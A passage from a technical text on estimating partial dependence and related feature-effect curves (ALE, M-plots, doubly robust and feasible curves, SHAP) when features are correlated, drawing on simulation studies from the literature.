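A flexible model still makes predictions where the data are sparse, and the kind of error it makes there depends on the type of model. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, examined this with a simulation in which $Y = X_1$ plus a little noise and $X_2$ has no effect. Both features are uniform on $[0,1]$ and so strongly correlated that the data lie close to the diagonal. Hooker and Mentch repeatedly drew 200 points and trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on each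 sample.

The forests learned to ignore $X_2$ near the diagonal but not in the empty corners. Any leaf that covers the corner $(1,0)$ must extend until it reaches data. If it extends upwards, it reaches points where both features are high, and the tree predicts about 1. If it extends to the left, it reaches points where both are low, and the tree predicts about 0. The forest averages these trees, so it predicts a value in between, although the true value is 1. As a result, its PD plots show a spurious effect of $X_2$.

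With neural networks trained on the same kind of data, the problem was instead that predictions far from the diagonal varied much more between training samples than predictions near it, so any single PD curve was unreliable.

The bias of a forest also depends on the true function. In a larger simulation with ten features, a linear outcome and 2,000 observations, the forests' average PD curve for $X_1$ was, if anything, slightly less flattened at the ends when $X_1$ and $X_2$ were strongly correlated. This is probably because both features now had a coefficient of 1. A leaf that reaches from $(1,0)$ to the data then contributes an effect of about 2 or about 0, and these average to the correct effect of 1. The neural networks' curves again became more variable. Linear regression was accurate at any correlation, as expected when the true function is linear.

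Hooker and Mentch mainly studied permutation importance, which measures how much a model's accuracy drops when one feature's values are shuffled. Shuffling creates the same unusual combinations as the PD average. When features were strongly correlated, forests and neural networks ranked $X_1$ and $X_2$ above three other features with the same coefficient. At low correlations, this excess importance disappeared in large samples. Permutation applied to the true function does not have this fault, so the error comes from estimating $m^*$, not from the averaging.

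*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019), the later version of the paper, also argues against using PD plots and similar tools to interpret black-box functions. The simulations support this advice when the target is the ground-truth PD, but not when it is the model PD.

### Four parts of the error

Heiß and colleagues split the error of a PD estimate into four parts. Imagine repeating a study many times, each time drawing new data, training a new model $\hat m$ and computing its PD. Let $\bar m(x)$ be the average prediction at $x$ over all these models. Then the mean squared error at $x_S$ is

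$$E\big[(\hat v_S - v_S^{m^*})^2\big] = (\text{model bias} + \text{estimation bias})^2 + \text{model variance} + \text{estimation variance}.$$

Estimation variance is the sampling error from averaging over $n$ rows, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Estimation bias can arise only if the model was trained on the same rows.

The two remaining parts concern the model itself:

$$
\begin{aligned}
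\text{model bias} &= \int \big(\bar m(x_S,x_C) - m^*(x_S,x_C)\big)\,dP(x_C),\\
\text{model variance} &\le \int \operatorname{Var}\big(\hat m(x_S,x_C)\big)\,dP(x_C).
\end{aligned}
$$

Both integrals use the marginal distribution of $X_C$, so errors at rare feature combinations get as much weight as they would if the features were independent. When overlap is weak, a forest's intermediate predictions in an empty corner of the feature space add to the model bias, and a neural network's unstable predictions there add to the model variance.

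Heiß and colleagues measured these parts in the simulation with $m^*(x) = x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$ and a correlation of 0.9. They added two irrelevant features and noise whose standard deviation was a fifth of the outcome's. They drew 30 data sets of 1,250 or 10,000 observations for each setting. They trained boosted trees with XGBoost, and an additive model with smooth curves for single features and smooth surfaces for pairs. They tuned one version of each model for accurate prediction and chose settings by hand to make another version overfit.

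The table gives the mean squared error of the PD curve for $x_1$, averaged over a grid of $x_1$ values. Here the models trained on 80% of the data, and the PD average used the other 20%. (For the overfitted models with 1,250 observations, the entries combine the published bias and variance.)

| Model | 1,250 observations | 10,000 observations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees, tuned | 0.301 | 0.180 |
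| Boosted trees, overfitted | 0.188 | 0.103 |
| Additive with pairs, tuned | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Additive with pairs, overfitted | 0.093 | 0.225 |

After centring, the true curve is the line $x_1$. A flat line, which ignores the feature, would have an error of about 0.9 on such a grid, so the tuned trees' error of 0.30 is about a third as large. Eight times as much data reduced the trees' error by only 40%.

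Almost all of this error is bias. In the smaller sample, the squared bias was 0.289, the model variance 0.012 and the estimation variance 0.0004. The bias must come from the model, because the rows used for the average were not part of the training data. Averaging over more rows would barely have reduced the error, since it reduces only the estimation variance.

The function's values suggest a source of the bias, which Heiß and colleagues don't investigate. The function is 0 at $(2,-2)$. The observations with a similar $x_1$ are around $(2,2)$, where the function is 8, and those with a similar $x_2$ are around $(-2,-2)$, where it is 4. A tree that uses either group to predict at $(2,-2)$ will predict too high a value. The interaction $x_1x_2$ is nearly always positive in this data set, but the PD at $x_1 = 2$ depends heavily on combinations where it is negative.

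The additive model did well because it had the right form. The true function is a sum of smooth functions of single features and one pair, and tuning kept the estimated surface simple enough to extrapolate correctly into the sparse regions. Correct assumptions can therefore give good estimates even when some combinations are rare, as they did for linear regression in Hooker and Mentch's simulation, but analysts working with real data can rarely be sure that a model has the right form.

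Prediction accuracy was a poor guide to the error of the PD curve. The overfitted trees predicted worse than the tuned ones on new data, but their PD curve for $x_1$ had a smaller error. Their curve for $x_2$ had a larger error, 0.270 against 0.123 in the larger sample.

The overfitted additive model is the clearest case of damage from sparse regions. With 10,000 observations its PD error was 0.225, nearly all of it variance. Heiß and colleagues also computed accumulated local effects (ALE), which average a model's local changes over combinations that do occur. The same model's ALE error for $x_1$ was 0.002. Its surface was accurate along the diagonal, where ALE uses it, and highly unstable away from it. (The error for PD was larger with 10,000 observations than with 1,250, but this is not necessarily an effect of sample size, because the overfitting settings also differed.)

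For the tuned trees, the ALE error was between 0.016 and 0.047 in the smaller sample, depending on which rows were averaged, and about 0.005 in the larger one. The highest error came from averaging over 250 held-out rows. ALE divides the feature's range into intervals, and there were about a hundred of them, so each held only two or three of those rows.

Heiß and colleagues measure each method against its own target, so these low errors don't make ALE a better estimate of the ground-truth PD. In this simulation, the true ALE curve is $x_1 + 0.45x_1^2$ up to a constant. Its mean squared distance from the true PD curve is about 0.24 over the middle 98% of $x_1$ values. Using the exact ALE curve as an estimate of the PD would therefore give an error about as large as that of the tuned trees.

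The study tested whether to compute PD on the training data or on held-out data. The difference in bias was negligible, and using all the data both to train the model and to compute PD generally gave lower errors than splitting it. Cross-validation, which trains several models on overlapping parts of the data and averages their curves, helped most with overfitted models because it reduces model variance. For the tuned trees, whose problem was bias, the three strategies gave errors of 0.281, 0.301 and 0.295.

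The same figures show that confidence intervals can mislead. Molnar and colleagues proposed intervals based on how much the PD varies when one refits the model. For the tuned trees in the smaller sample, the standard deviation of the curve was about 0.11, so an interval of two standard deviations would extend about 0.22 to either side. The typical bias was 0.54, so the interval would miss the true curve over much of its range, yet be narrow enough to make the estimate look trustworthy.

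Heiß and colleagues did not run the same function with independent features, so we cannot attribute the whole error to correlation. Their other two simulations have independent features but use different functions. In one of them, the tuned trees' PD errors fell by roughly 80% when the sample grew from 1,250 to 10,000. We would expect this contrast with the 40% drop if the trees estimated poorly in sparse regions, but the functions also differ.

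### Doubly robust estimation

When the target is the ground truth, Liu and colleagues recommend FastPD only as an exploratory tool and advise supplementing it with semiparametric or doubly robust estimators. They don't explain why, but the reason follows from the error decomposition. Averaging removes none of the model bias from an ordinary PD estimate, whereas a doubly robust estimator uses the observed outcomes to correct the model's PD.

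For a continuous feature, the usual method comes from *Nonparametric methods for doubly robust estimation of continuous treatment effects* (Kennedy, Ma and colleagues, 2017). In PD notation, it works as follows.

1. Divide the sample into parts. Leaving one part out, fit a regression model $\hat m$ and estimate the overlap weight $w$. The weight equals $f_S(x_S)/f(x_S \mid x_C)$, so this requires an estimate of the density of $X_S$ given the remaining features.
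2. For each observation $i$ in the part left out, compute a corrected value, the "pseudo-outcome":
$$\xi_i = \hat v_S^{\hat m}\big(X_S^{(i)}\big) + \hat w\big(X^{(i)}\big)\,\Big(Y^{(i)} - \hat m\big(X^{(i)}\big)\Big).$$
3. Regress the pseudo-outcomes on $X_S$ with a flexible one-dimensional method, such as fitting a straight line to the observations around each point.
4. Repeat with each part left out in turn, and average the resulting curves.

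The pseudo-outcome for an observation is the model's ordinary PD at that observation's $x_S$ plus the model's weighted error for the observation. The error gets more weight if the observation's combination of features is rarer than it would be under independence.

For flats with lifts, the true mean rent is 1,000 euros in low buildings and 1,200 in tall ones, and the true PD is 1,100. Suppose a model wrongly predicts 1,100 for the low buildings, so that its PD is 1,150. Low buildings contain one sixth of the flats with lifts, and these flats have an average residual of −100 and a weight of 3. The correction is $-100 \cdot 3 \cdot \tfrac16 = -50$, and adding it to 1,150 gives the true PD of 1,100.

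If the estimated weight were 2 instead of 3, the correction would be −33 and the result 1,117. That is still much closer than 1,150. If the model were right, the residuals would average zero in each kind of building and a wrong weight would do no harm. In general, for given $\hat m$ and $\hat w$, and leaving aside the sampling error in the model's own PD,

$$E[\xi \mid X_S = x_S] - v_S^{m^*}(x_S) = E\big[(\hat w - w)(m^* - \hat m) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

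The bias is zero if either the model or the weight is correct, hence the name "doubly robust". If both are slightly wrong, the bias is at most the product of their typical errors, which is 0.01 if each is 0.1.

With independent features, $w$ is 1 everywhere and the PD is the mean outcome given $X_S$, so an ordinary regression of $Y$ on $X_S$ would estimate it without a model of the other features. Liu and colleagues' advice is therefore useful mainly when the features are dependent. This fits the overlap condition better than it fits their claim that identification without further restrictions requires a product measure.

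### An application to surgery

Bonvini, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Flexibly Estimating and Interpreting Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Laparoscopic Surgery*, adapted the method to PD curves of a treatment effect. They compared keyhole surgery with open surgery for an inflamed gallbladder in 116,234 patients from three US states. After adjustment, the risk of a complication or an unusually long hospital stay was 6 to 7 percentage points lower with keyhole surgery. They wanted to know how this benefit varies with age and a score for the patient's prior risk.

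Bonvini and colleagues estimated a PD curve to avoid attributing to age a difference that is due to risk. Their pseudo-outcome combines estimates of the treatment effect and of each patient's chance of having keyhole surgery, and applies the same density ratio as above. The benefit was greatest between the ages of 60 and 70. A plain curve by age and an additive model gave similar results.

This agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Age and risk were highly correlated, so before the analysis Bonvini and colleagues replaced the risk score with the part of it that age and sepsis don't explain. This makes the new score nearly uncorrelated with age, and the three curves would coincide if the features were independent. The replacement also avoids much of the overlap problem, but it changes what the PD for age measures. The curve now holds fixed how risky patients are for their age, so it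 includes any effect age has through the usual rise in risk as patients get older.

The estimators were tested in a simulation with two normally distributed characteristics that modify the effect. At a correlation of 0.2, the error fell as the sample grew from 500 to 2,000. The doubly robust PD estimate was about as accurate as an additive model, and slightly more accurate above 1,500 observations. With 1,000 observations, the errors of both methods rose as the correlation increased, but those of the PD estimate rose more. The true effect was additive, which favoured the additive model.

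Bonvini and colleagues suggest that correlation makes the estimated conditional density less stable. This can't be the whole explanation, because the weights would vary widely even if we knew the density exactly. The average squared weight among observations with a given $x_1$ is

$$E\big[w(X)^2 \mid X_1 = x_1\big] = V(x_1),$$

the same factor as in the variance calculation for marginal integration. The simulation also doesn't test the protection against a wrong model, since both the outcome models and the form of the density were correct.

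### Large weights

In the binary example with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 1,000 observations, the weight at $(1,0)$ is $0.25/0.005 = 50$. The earlier tree pools the five people there with everybody else at $X_1 = 1$ and has a PD of 0.99 instead of 0.5. A doubly robust correction with the true weights removes this bias on average, but the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.31. The error is this large because the correction depends on five residuals, each multiplied by 50, and on how many people happen to be at $(1,0)$.

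The problem is worse in Heiß and colleagues' simulation. At a correlation of 0.9, $V$ is infinite at every $x_1$, so the correction would have infinite variance even with the true weights. Doubly robust estimation therefore helps little in the setting where the boosted trees' curve most needed correction. The squared weight, averaged over all values of $x_1$, is already infinite at a correlation of 0.5.

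In practice one also has to estimate the weights. Klyne and Shah (2023), in *Average Partial Effect Estimation Using Double Machine Learning*, address a similar problem, estimating the average slope of $m^*$ in one feature. Their correction uses the slope of the log density of that feature given the others, which also involves dividing by a density. They warn that simple estimates become unstable where the estimated density is small. They also cite a result on the best possible accuracy, which implies that with ten other features and only limited smoothness, halving the expected squared error takes roughly 180 times as much data.

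To make the task manageable, they assume that the feature of interest equals a function of the other features plus noise, and that the other features may affect the spread of the noise but not its shape. They then need to estimate two regressions and the density of a single variable. Bonvini and colleagues estimate their density in the same way. If the assumption is wrong, the weights are wrong too, and the estimate relies more heavily on the regression model.

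(Klyne and Shah call their quantity the average slope of the PD plot. This is true for independent features and for additive functions, but not in general. If $m^*(x) = x_S^2x_C$ and both features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, the average slope is $2\rho$, while the PD is flat.)

A common remedy for extreme weights is to cap them or set a lower limit on the density. This reduces the variance, but it makes $\hat w$ too small at the rare combinations, where $\hat m$ is likely to be least reliable. By the product formula, the remaining bias is the model's error there multiplied by the missing weight. A low enough cap removes most of the correction. One can also report the curve only over a range where the weights are moderate, which leaves the target unchanged but omits part of the curve.

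### Missing combinations

No choice of weights can correct the model for feature combinations with no observed outcomes. In the city, both the linear model and the decision tree correctly predict the mean rent of the existing flats without lifts. Their residuals therefore average zero, and so does the doubly robust correction. The two models' PDs without a lift still differ by 50 euros, however many flats we observe.

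Averaging the weights can reveal a lack of overlap. If overlap holds, the true weights of the observations with a given $x_S$ average exactly 1. For flats with lifts, the average is $\tfrac16 \cdot 3 + \tfrac56 \cdot 0.6 = 1$. Flats without lifts all have a weight of $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$, so their average is also 0.5. It is below 1 because half of the building heights in the PD average never occur without a lift. In a finite sample, an average well below 1 can also mean that the combinations with the largest weights exist but are too rare to have appeared.

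## Feature-effect summaries that avoid unobserved combinations

If the PD average includes feature combinations that never occur, and no restriction on the regression function is credible, an analyst can still report one of several summaries that use only combinations that do occur. These summaries measure different things, and none equals the ground-truth PD without a further assumption.

### The conditional mean curve

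The simplest change to the PD formula is to average over the conditional distribution of the remaining features instead of the marginal one:

$$M_S(x_S) = \int m(x_S, x_C)\, dP(x_C \mid x_S).$$

This is the conditional average that Friedman considered and rejected. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, calls a plot of it an M-plot, for "marginal plot". (The name is unfortunate, because the average is conditional. It refers to ignoring the other features altogether.)

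For the true regression function, the law of total expectation gives

$$M_S(x_S) = E[Y \mid X_S = x_S],$$

which is just the regression of the outcome on the feature of interest alone. It is identified for almost every $x_S$ however strongly the features depend on one another, and estimating it doesn't require a model of the other features.

The M-plot gives the rent we should expect for a flat in the city if all we know is whether it has a lift. It is a poor guide to how much a lift adds to the rent, because it also includes the effect of building height. Apley compares this to omitted-variable bias in regression. In one of his simulations, the outcome is $X_1 + X_2^2$ and the two features are nearly equal. The M-plots of a fitted tree looked much the same for both features, although the true effect is linear for $X_1$ and quadratic for $X_2$.

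### Accumulated local effects

Apley proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both this mixing and the extrapolation in PD. ALE averages changes in the function rather than its level:

$$\mathrm{ALE}_S(x_S) = \int_{z_0}^{x_S} E\Big[\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_S}(z, X_C)\,\Big|\, X_S = z\Big]\,dz - \text{constant}.$$

The starting point $z_0$ is near the lower end of the feature's range, and the constant gives the curve a mean of zero.

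To estimate ALE for a fitted model, one divides the range of $X_S$ into intervals. For each observation, one subtracts the prediction at the lower end of its interval from the prediction at the upper end, leaving the observation's other features unchanged. One then averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right. This takes two predictions per observation, whereas a PD curve on a grid of 50 values takes 50.

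Taking differences removes whatever the other features contribute on their own. If $m = x_1 + x_2^2$, moving $x_1$ from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.1 to $m$ for every value of $x_2$. ALE therefore recovers each part of an additive function up to a constant, as PD does. In Apley's simulations with nearly equal features, ALE recovered these parts accurately for trees and neural networks whose PD curves were badly wrong.

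Identifying the ALE requires more from the data than identifying the M-plot. The data must show how $m^*$ changes with $X_S$ while $X_C$ stays fixed, so $X_S$ must vary at least a little among individuals with the same $X_C$. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are always equal, the data determine neither the ALE nor the PD. The range of $X_S$ must also have no gaps. With data only in $[0, 0.4]^2$ and $[0.6, 1]^2$, the data determine how the ALE changes within each block but not how much it changes between them.

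Large empty regions do not prevent identification of the ALE if these two conditions hold. In the two-block distribution, where the blocks touch at $\tfrac12$, half of the combinations are missing, but the ALE of a continuously differentiable $m^*$ is still identified. For $m^* = x_1x_2$, it has slope $\tfrac14$ up to $x_1 = \tfrac12$ and slope $\tfrac34$ after that. Adding to $m^*$ a smooth interaction that is zero on both blocks and large in the empty corners would change the PD but not the ALE.

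The method works less well for features that can't change in small steps. For a flat in a tall building, the "local" effect of a lift is the rent with a lift minus the rent without it, which again requires the missing rent $m^*(0,1)$.

Comparing distant points on an ALE curve also requires care. Each slope is an average over the individuals at that value of $X_S$, and those individuals differ from one value to the next. The rise from one end of the curve to the other therefore adds up small effects on many groups and may not equal the effect of a large change in $X_S$ on any of them.

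### Four curves for one function

The simulation function of Heiß and colleagues, $m^*(x) = x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$ with standard normal features and correlation 0.9, shows how far the curves can differ. Overlap holds, so all the curves are identified and any differences between them come from their definitions.

The PD for $x_1$ is $x_1 + \tfrac12$. For the M-plot we need $E[X_2 \mid x_1] = 0.9x_1$ and $E[X_2^2 \mid x_1] = 0.81x_1^2 + 0.19$, which give

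$$M_1(x_1) = x_1 + \tfrac12\big(0.81x_1^2 + 0.19\big) + 0.9x_1^2 = x_1 + 1.305x_1^2 + 0.095.$$

ALE averages the slope of $m^*$ in $x_1$, which is $1 + x_2$, among individuals with $x_1 = z$. This average is $1 + 0.9z$, and integrating it over $z$ gives $x_1 + 0.45x_1^2$ up to a constant.

The M-plot has an extra $0.855x_1^2$ because $X_2$ changes along with $x_1$. Of this, $0.405x_1^2$ comes from the term $x_2^2/2$, which doesn't involve $x_1$. The other $0.45x_1^2$ comes from the change in $X_2$ within the product $x_1x_2$.

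A fourth curve comes from a functional decomposition that Giles Hooker proposed in 2007. It writes a function of two features as the sum of a constant $m_0$, main effects $m_1(x_1)$ and $m_2(x_2)$, and an interaction $m_{12}(x_1,x_2)$.

Without a further rule the split is arbitrary, since we could move any function of $x_1$ from $m_1$ into $m_{12}$. Hooker requires the main effects to have mean zero and the interaction to be uncorrelated with everything that a single feature can express:

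$$E\big[m_{12}(X_1,X_2)\,g(X_1)\big] = E\big[m_{12}(X_1,X_2)\,h(X_2)\big] = 0 \quad\text{for all } g \text{ and } h.$$

The averages use the joint distribution of the features, so combinations that never occur have no influence. It follows that $m_0 + m_1 + m_2$ is the best additive approximation to the function, in the least-squares sense, on the data. (With the product of the marginals in place of the joint distribution, the main effects would be the PD curves, centred at zero. Hiabu and colleagues obtain the PD as a constant plus a main effect too, from a rule based on marginal averages.)

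In the example only the product $x_1x_2$ needs splitting. By symmetry it contributes $a(x_1^2 - 1)$ to one main effect and $a(x_2^2 - 1)$ to the other. Taking averages given $x_1$, the condition on the interaction becomes

$$0.9\,(x_1^2 - 1) = a\,(x_1^2 - 1) + 0.81\,a\,(x_1^2 - 1),$$

so $a = 0.9/1.81 \approx 0.497$. The interaction that remains has only about 1% of the variance of $x_1x_2$. At this correlation, a product of two features is almost an additive function on the data, which helps to explain why models have such trouble learning what it does elsewhere.

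| Curve for $x_1$ | Formula, up to a constant | Change from $-2$ to 0 | Change from 0 to 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial dependence | $x_1$ | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| M-plot | $x_1 + 1.305x_1^2$ | −3.2 | +7.2 |
| ALE | $x_1 + 0.45x_1^2$ | +0.2 | +3.8 |
| Hooker's main effect | $x_1 + 0.497x_1^2$ | 0.0 | +4.0 |

All four curves correctly describe the same function, but on the left half of the range one rises, another falls and two are nearly flat.

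Apley discusses the simpler case $m = x_1x_2$, where the PD for $x_1$ is zero and the ALE is the parabola $\tfrac{\rho}{2}(x_1^2 - 1)$. (His printed formula lacks the factor $\tfrac12$ that his definition implies.) He suggests that the parabola may be more revealing when the correlation is high, because the slope in $x_1$ is then mostly positive for individuals with positive $x_1$ and mostly negative for the others. But he considers the debate "largely academic", because nobody should interpret main effects alone when there is a strong interaction.

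Hooker's main effect is identified if no non-constant function of $X_S$ equals a function of $X_C$. This is the same condition as for additive functions, but $m^*$ doesn't have to be additive. In the city example, the main effect of a lift is 100 euros regardless of what a flat in a tall building without a lift would cost, because an additive function fits the three existing rents exactly. The condition fails in the two-block distribution.

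The decomposition is harder to compute than the other curves. Apley regards ALE as far more efficient, and Hooker and Mentch concede that the version for dependent features does not easily yield a permutation-based diagnostic.

### When ALE equals partial dependence

The formula that Zhang and colleagues use to recover a dose-response curve from slopes is ALE with a different constant. In their notation, $\theta_C(u)$ is the average slope among individuals with exposure $T = u$. Let $A(t) = \int_{z_0}^t \theta_C(u)\,du$, which is the ALE before centring. Then

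$$E[Y] + E\Big[\int_T^t \theta_C(u)\,du\Big] = E[Y] + A(t) - E[A(T)] = E[Y] + \mathrm{ALE}(t).$$

The formula always gives the ALE of the true regression function, shifted vertically so that its mean equals the mean outcome. Under the first assumption, $m'(t) = \theta_C(t)$, the PD and the ALE have the same slope everywhere. Under the second, $E[m(T)] = E[Y]$, the PD has the same mean as the recentred ALE. Both assumptions hold exactly when the PD and the recentred ALE are the same curve.

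The function from the table violates both assumptions. The mean outcome is 1.4, so the formula gives $x_1 + 0.45x_1^2 + 0.95$. At $x_1 = 2$ this is 4.75, while the PD is 2.5. An analyst who doubts the assumptions can still report the estimated curve as an ALE curve. It is still identified, but it no longer describes what would happen if everyone had the same exposure.

### Moving people to the nearest feasible value

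Bao and Schomaker keep the idea of setting everybody's exposure and change what happens to those for whom the chosen value is out of reach. First they need a definition of "out of reach". For individuals with remaining features $x_C$, let $A_\alpha(x_C)$ be the set of values of $X_S$ with the highest conditional density that together have probability $\alpha$, say 95%. The non-overlap ratio is the share of the population for whom a value lies outside this set:

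$$\tau_\alpha(x_S) = P\big(x_S \notin A_\alpha(X_C)\big).$$

Next they define $d(x_S, x_C)$ as $x_S$ itself if it lies in $A_\alpha(x_C)$, and otherwise as the nearest value that does. The feasible dose-response curve averages over these adjusted values:

$$v_S^{\text{feasible}}(x_S) = \int m^*\big(d(x_S, x_C),\, x_C\big)\, dP(x_C).$$

One in five flats in the city's low buildings has a lift, so both values are feasible there. Tall buildings always have one, so the non-overlap ratio for "no lift" is 0.5. At "no lift", the feasible curve is the mean rent with no lifts in low buildings and tall buildings left as they are, which is $0.5 \cdot 900 + 0.5 \cdot 1200 = 1050$ euros. The mean is 1,100 euros when every flat has a lift. The 50-euro difference is the effect of removing every lift that the building rules allow the city to remove. It is also the PD effect in the decision tree from the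 first section, which ignores lifts in tall buildings.

An alternative, which Bao and Schomaker call trimming, averages only over individuals for whom the feature value is feasible. It gives 900 euros for "no lift", averaging over only low buildings, and 1,100 euros for "lift", averaging over all buildings. Because the population changes from one point of the curve to the next, the 200-euro difference again includes an effect of height.

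The non-overlap ratio measures how rare a combination is, not whether the PD is identified. With two normal features at correlation 0.9, the ground-truth PD is identified everywhere, yet at $\alpha = 0.95$ the ratio is 34% at $x_1 = 0$ and 90% at $x_1 = 2$. For the function in the table, the feasible curve at a target of 2 is about 2.1, not far from the PD of 2.5, but the average value of $x_1$ individuals receive is only 0.81. Because individuals fall short of the target, feasible curves tend to flatten towards the ends of the range, and a reader could easily conclude that the feature's effect levels off there.

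Bao and Schomaker ran three sets of simulations, each with 1,000 samples of 1,000 observations. In the first set, they estimated curves for a linear, a logarithmic and a sinusoidal outcome. When the true function was linear, extrapolation worked and the standard curve was accurate even at extreme values. With the other two functions, errors grew at the extremes, but less for the feasible curve. In the second set, a binary confounder split the population into two groups. When the groups' exposures barely overlapped, the ratio rose to 50% at the extremes and the errors of all the curves increased, but the feasible curve was again more accurate than the standard one. The third set imitated a drug trial in which concentrations below 0.2 milligrams per litre could not occur. The true standard curve rose steeply near zero, in this impossible range, while the feasible curve did not.

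Each estimate was measured against its own target, so the smaller errors show that the feasible curve is easier to estimate. They don't show that it is closer to the standard curve, which it isn't meant to match at extreme values.

In the trial of HIV-positive children, Bao and Schomaker analysed the 83 of 125 children on efavirenz who had complete records at week 36. Viral failure meant more than 100 copies of the virus per millilitre of blood. At support levels of 90%, 95% and 99%, the non-overlap ratio was close to zero for concentrations between about 1 and 3.5 milligrams per litre, and it rose below and above that range. The feasible and standard curves were similar within the range but separated outside it, where the trimmed curve became unstable.

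The feasible values depend on an estimate of a whole conditional distribution given several covariates, and a sample of 83 is small for estimating that. Bao and Schomaker acknowledge that the choice of $\alpha$ and of the density estimator can affect the results. Because the target depends on the data, the usual justification for bootstrap intervals doesn't apply, although in their simulations the intervals were reasonably accurate in well-supported regions.

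### Separate curves for separate regions

We can also avoid missing combinations by splitting the feature space into regions where the features are roughly independent and drawing a curve for each. If we split the city's flats by building height, the low buildings give a lift effect of 100 euros. The tall buildings give no estimate, because they contain no flats to compare. Splitting the two-block distribution at $\tfrac12$ gives two squares, and the features are independent within each. PD, M-plot and ALE then agree within each square up to a constant, and the data determine all of them.

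With real data one has to find the regions. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *Model-agnostic Feature Importance and Effects with Dependent Features*, look for subgroups within which the distribution of the features is more homogeneous, and compute PD inside each. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, choose regions according to how much two explanations of a model disagree there. For the M-plot and PD, they show that the disagreement within a region is

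$$M_S(x_S) - v_S(x_S) = \int \Big(\frac{1}{w(x_S,x_C)} - 1\Big)\, m(x_S,x_C)\, dP(x_C),$$

where $w$ is the overlap weight and all distributions refer to the region alone. If the features are independent within the region, the weight is 1 and the difference is zero for every model. The algorithm grows a decision tree. At each step it tries a limited number of splits on each feature, keeps the one that most reduces the total disagreement, and later undoes splits that achieved little.

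Herbinger and colleagues applied this to hourly Capital Bikeshare rentals from 2011 and 2012. They trained boosted trees on ten time and weather features and used 1,000 test observations to search for regions. Over the whole data set, the M-plots for temperature and humidity differed widely from the PD curves at low and high values. After splits on hour of day and temperature, they nearly coincided.

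They then repeated the analysis with three kinds of model (boosted trees, neural networks and random forests) and five random seeds. The table shows how much of the original disagreement between M-plots and PD curves remained on test data:

| Levels of splits | Boosted trees | Neural network | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 36% | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 16% | 15% | 18% |
| 3 | 11% | 11% | 16% |

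Three levels of splits can produce up to eight regions, each with its own set of curves. Herbinger and colleagues say the method works best when effects change abruptly, and smooth changes may require many regions. Splitting on temperature also shortens the range each temperature curve covers, so a cold day and a hot one may no longer be on the same curve.

Agreement between the M-plot and the PD within a region is reassuring about the model, but it is weaker evidence about the true regression function. Both are computed from the fitted model, so they can agree because the model has smoothed over an interaction in a corner of the feature space with few data.

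### True to the model or true to the data

The choice of curve is part of a dispute about whether explanations should use marginal or conditional averages. Most of the dispute concerns SHAP values, which build on the same averages. For a single feature, marginal SHAP values start from the PD and conditional SHAP values from the M-plot.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the application. In their first case, a bank has turned down a loan applicant who wants to know what to change, so the explanation should be true to the bank's model. They trained a logistic regression on data from the lender LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and set the top features to their averages one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they ranked features by marginal SHAP values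 than by conditional ones. This was more or less inevitable, because in a linear model the marginal SHAP value is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, the feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is exactly how much the log odds fall when the feature is set to its mean.

Chen and colleagues' second case is biological discovery, where the particular model matters less than the process behind the data. They used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP values. They explain that a lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and that conditional SHAP values spread the credit back across the group.

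This result is weaker support for conditional averages than it seems. If we had the true function, marginal SHAP values would be zero for the 960 irrelevant genes and non-zero for the other 40, while conditional values would also be non-zero for any irrelevant gene correlated with a relevant one. Conditional averaging helped because it made up for errors in the lasso. An elastic net, a regression that keeps correlated genes together, did about as well with marginal SHAP values. It took seconds to fit, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours.

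The slogan also combines two separate choices, which function to explain ($\hat m$ or $m^*$) and which distribution to average over. The ground-truth PD describes the process behind the data but still averages over the marginal distribution.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal averages on causal grounds. They treat the model as a mechanism whose inputs cause its output. Changing one input of a computer program does not change the others, so after such an intervention the others keep their marginal distribution, whatever the causal relations among the real features.

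This works for a fitted model, but it doesn't automatically carry over to interventions in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) derives the average that results when someone changes a real feature. If two features are correlated only because of a common cause, changing the first doesn't change the second, so the average is taken over the second feature's marginal distribution. If the first causes the second, changing the first also changes the second, so the average is taken over the second feature's conditional distribution given the first. The training course and the promotion were an example of this causal relationship, and the conditional average gave the correct total effect while the PD did not.

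The usual objection to marginal averages is that they depend on unobserved combinations of features. Hooker and Mentch point out that shuffling pregnancy status in a data set that also records gender produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. They recommend either removing a feature and refitting the model, or permuting the feature conditionally on the others.

Defenders of marginal averages object that conditional averages attribute to a feature the effects of other features correlated with it. Chen and colleagues give an example using health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, yet it received a non-zero conditional SHAP value because it is correlated with the inputs. Chen and colleagues consider this useful because it can reveal that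 a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute removed from its inputs.

Hiabu and colleagues accept both objections. They conclude that with correlated features, an explanation of a single prediction is meaningful only if it shows the interactions explicitly, and they recommend showing all of a model's main effects and interactions instead. This is practical only if the model has few high-order interactions, and if the effects are computed with marginal averages, they still depend on how the model extrapolates.

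Suppressor variables, studied in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023), are a useful test case. They have no association with the outcome but improve predictions when combined with another feature. For example, one microphone might record a signal plus background noise, while a second records only noise that is correlated with the noise in the first. The second recording contains no information about the signal by itself, but subtracting a multiple of it from the first makes the signal clearer.

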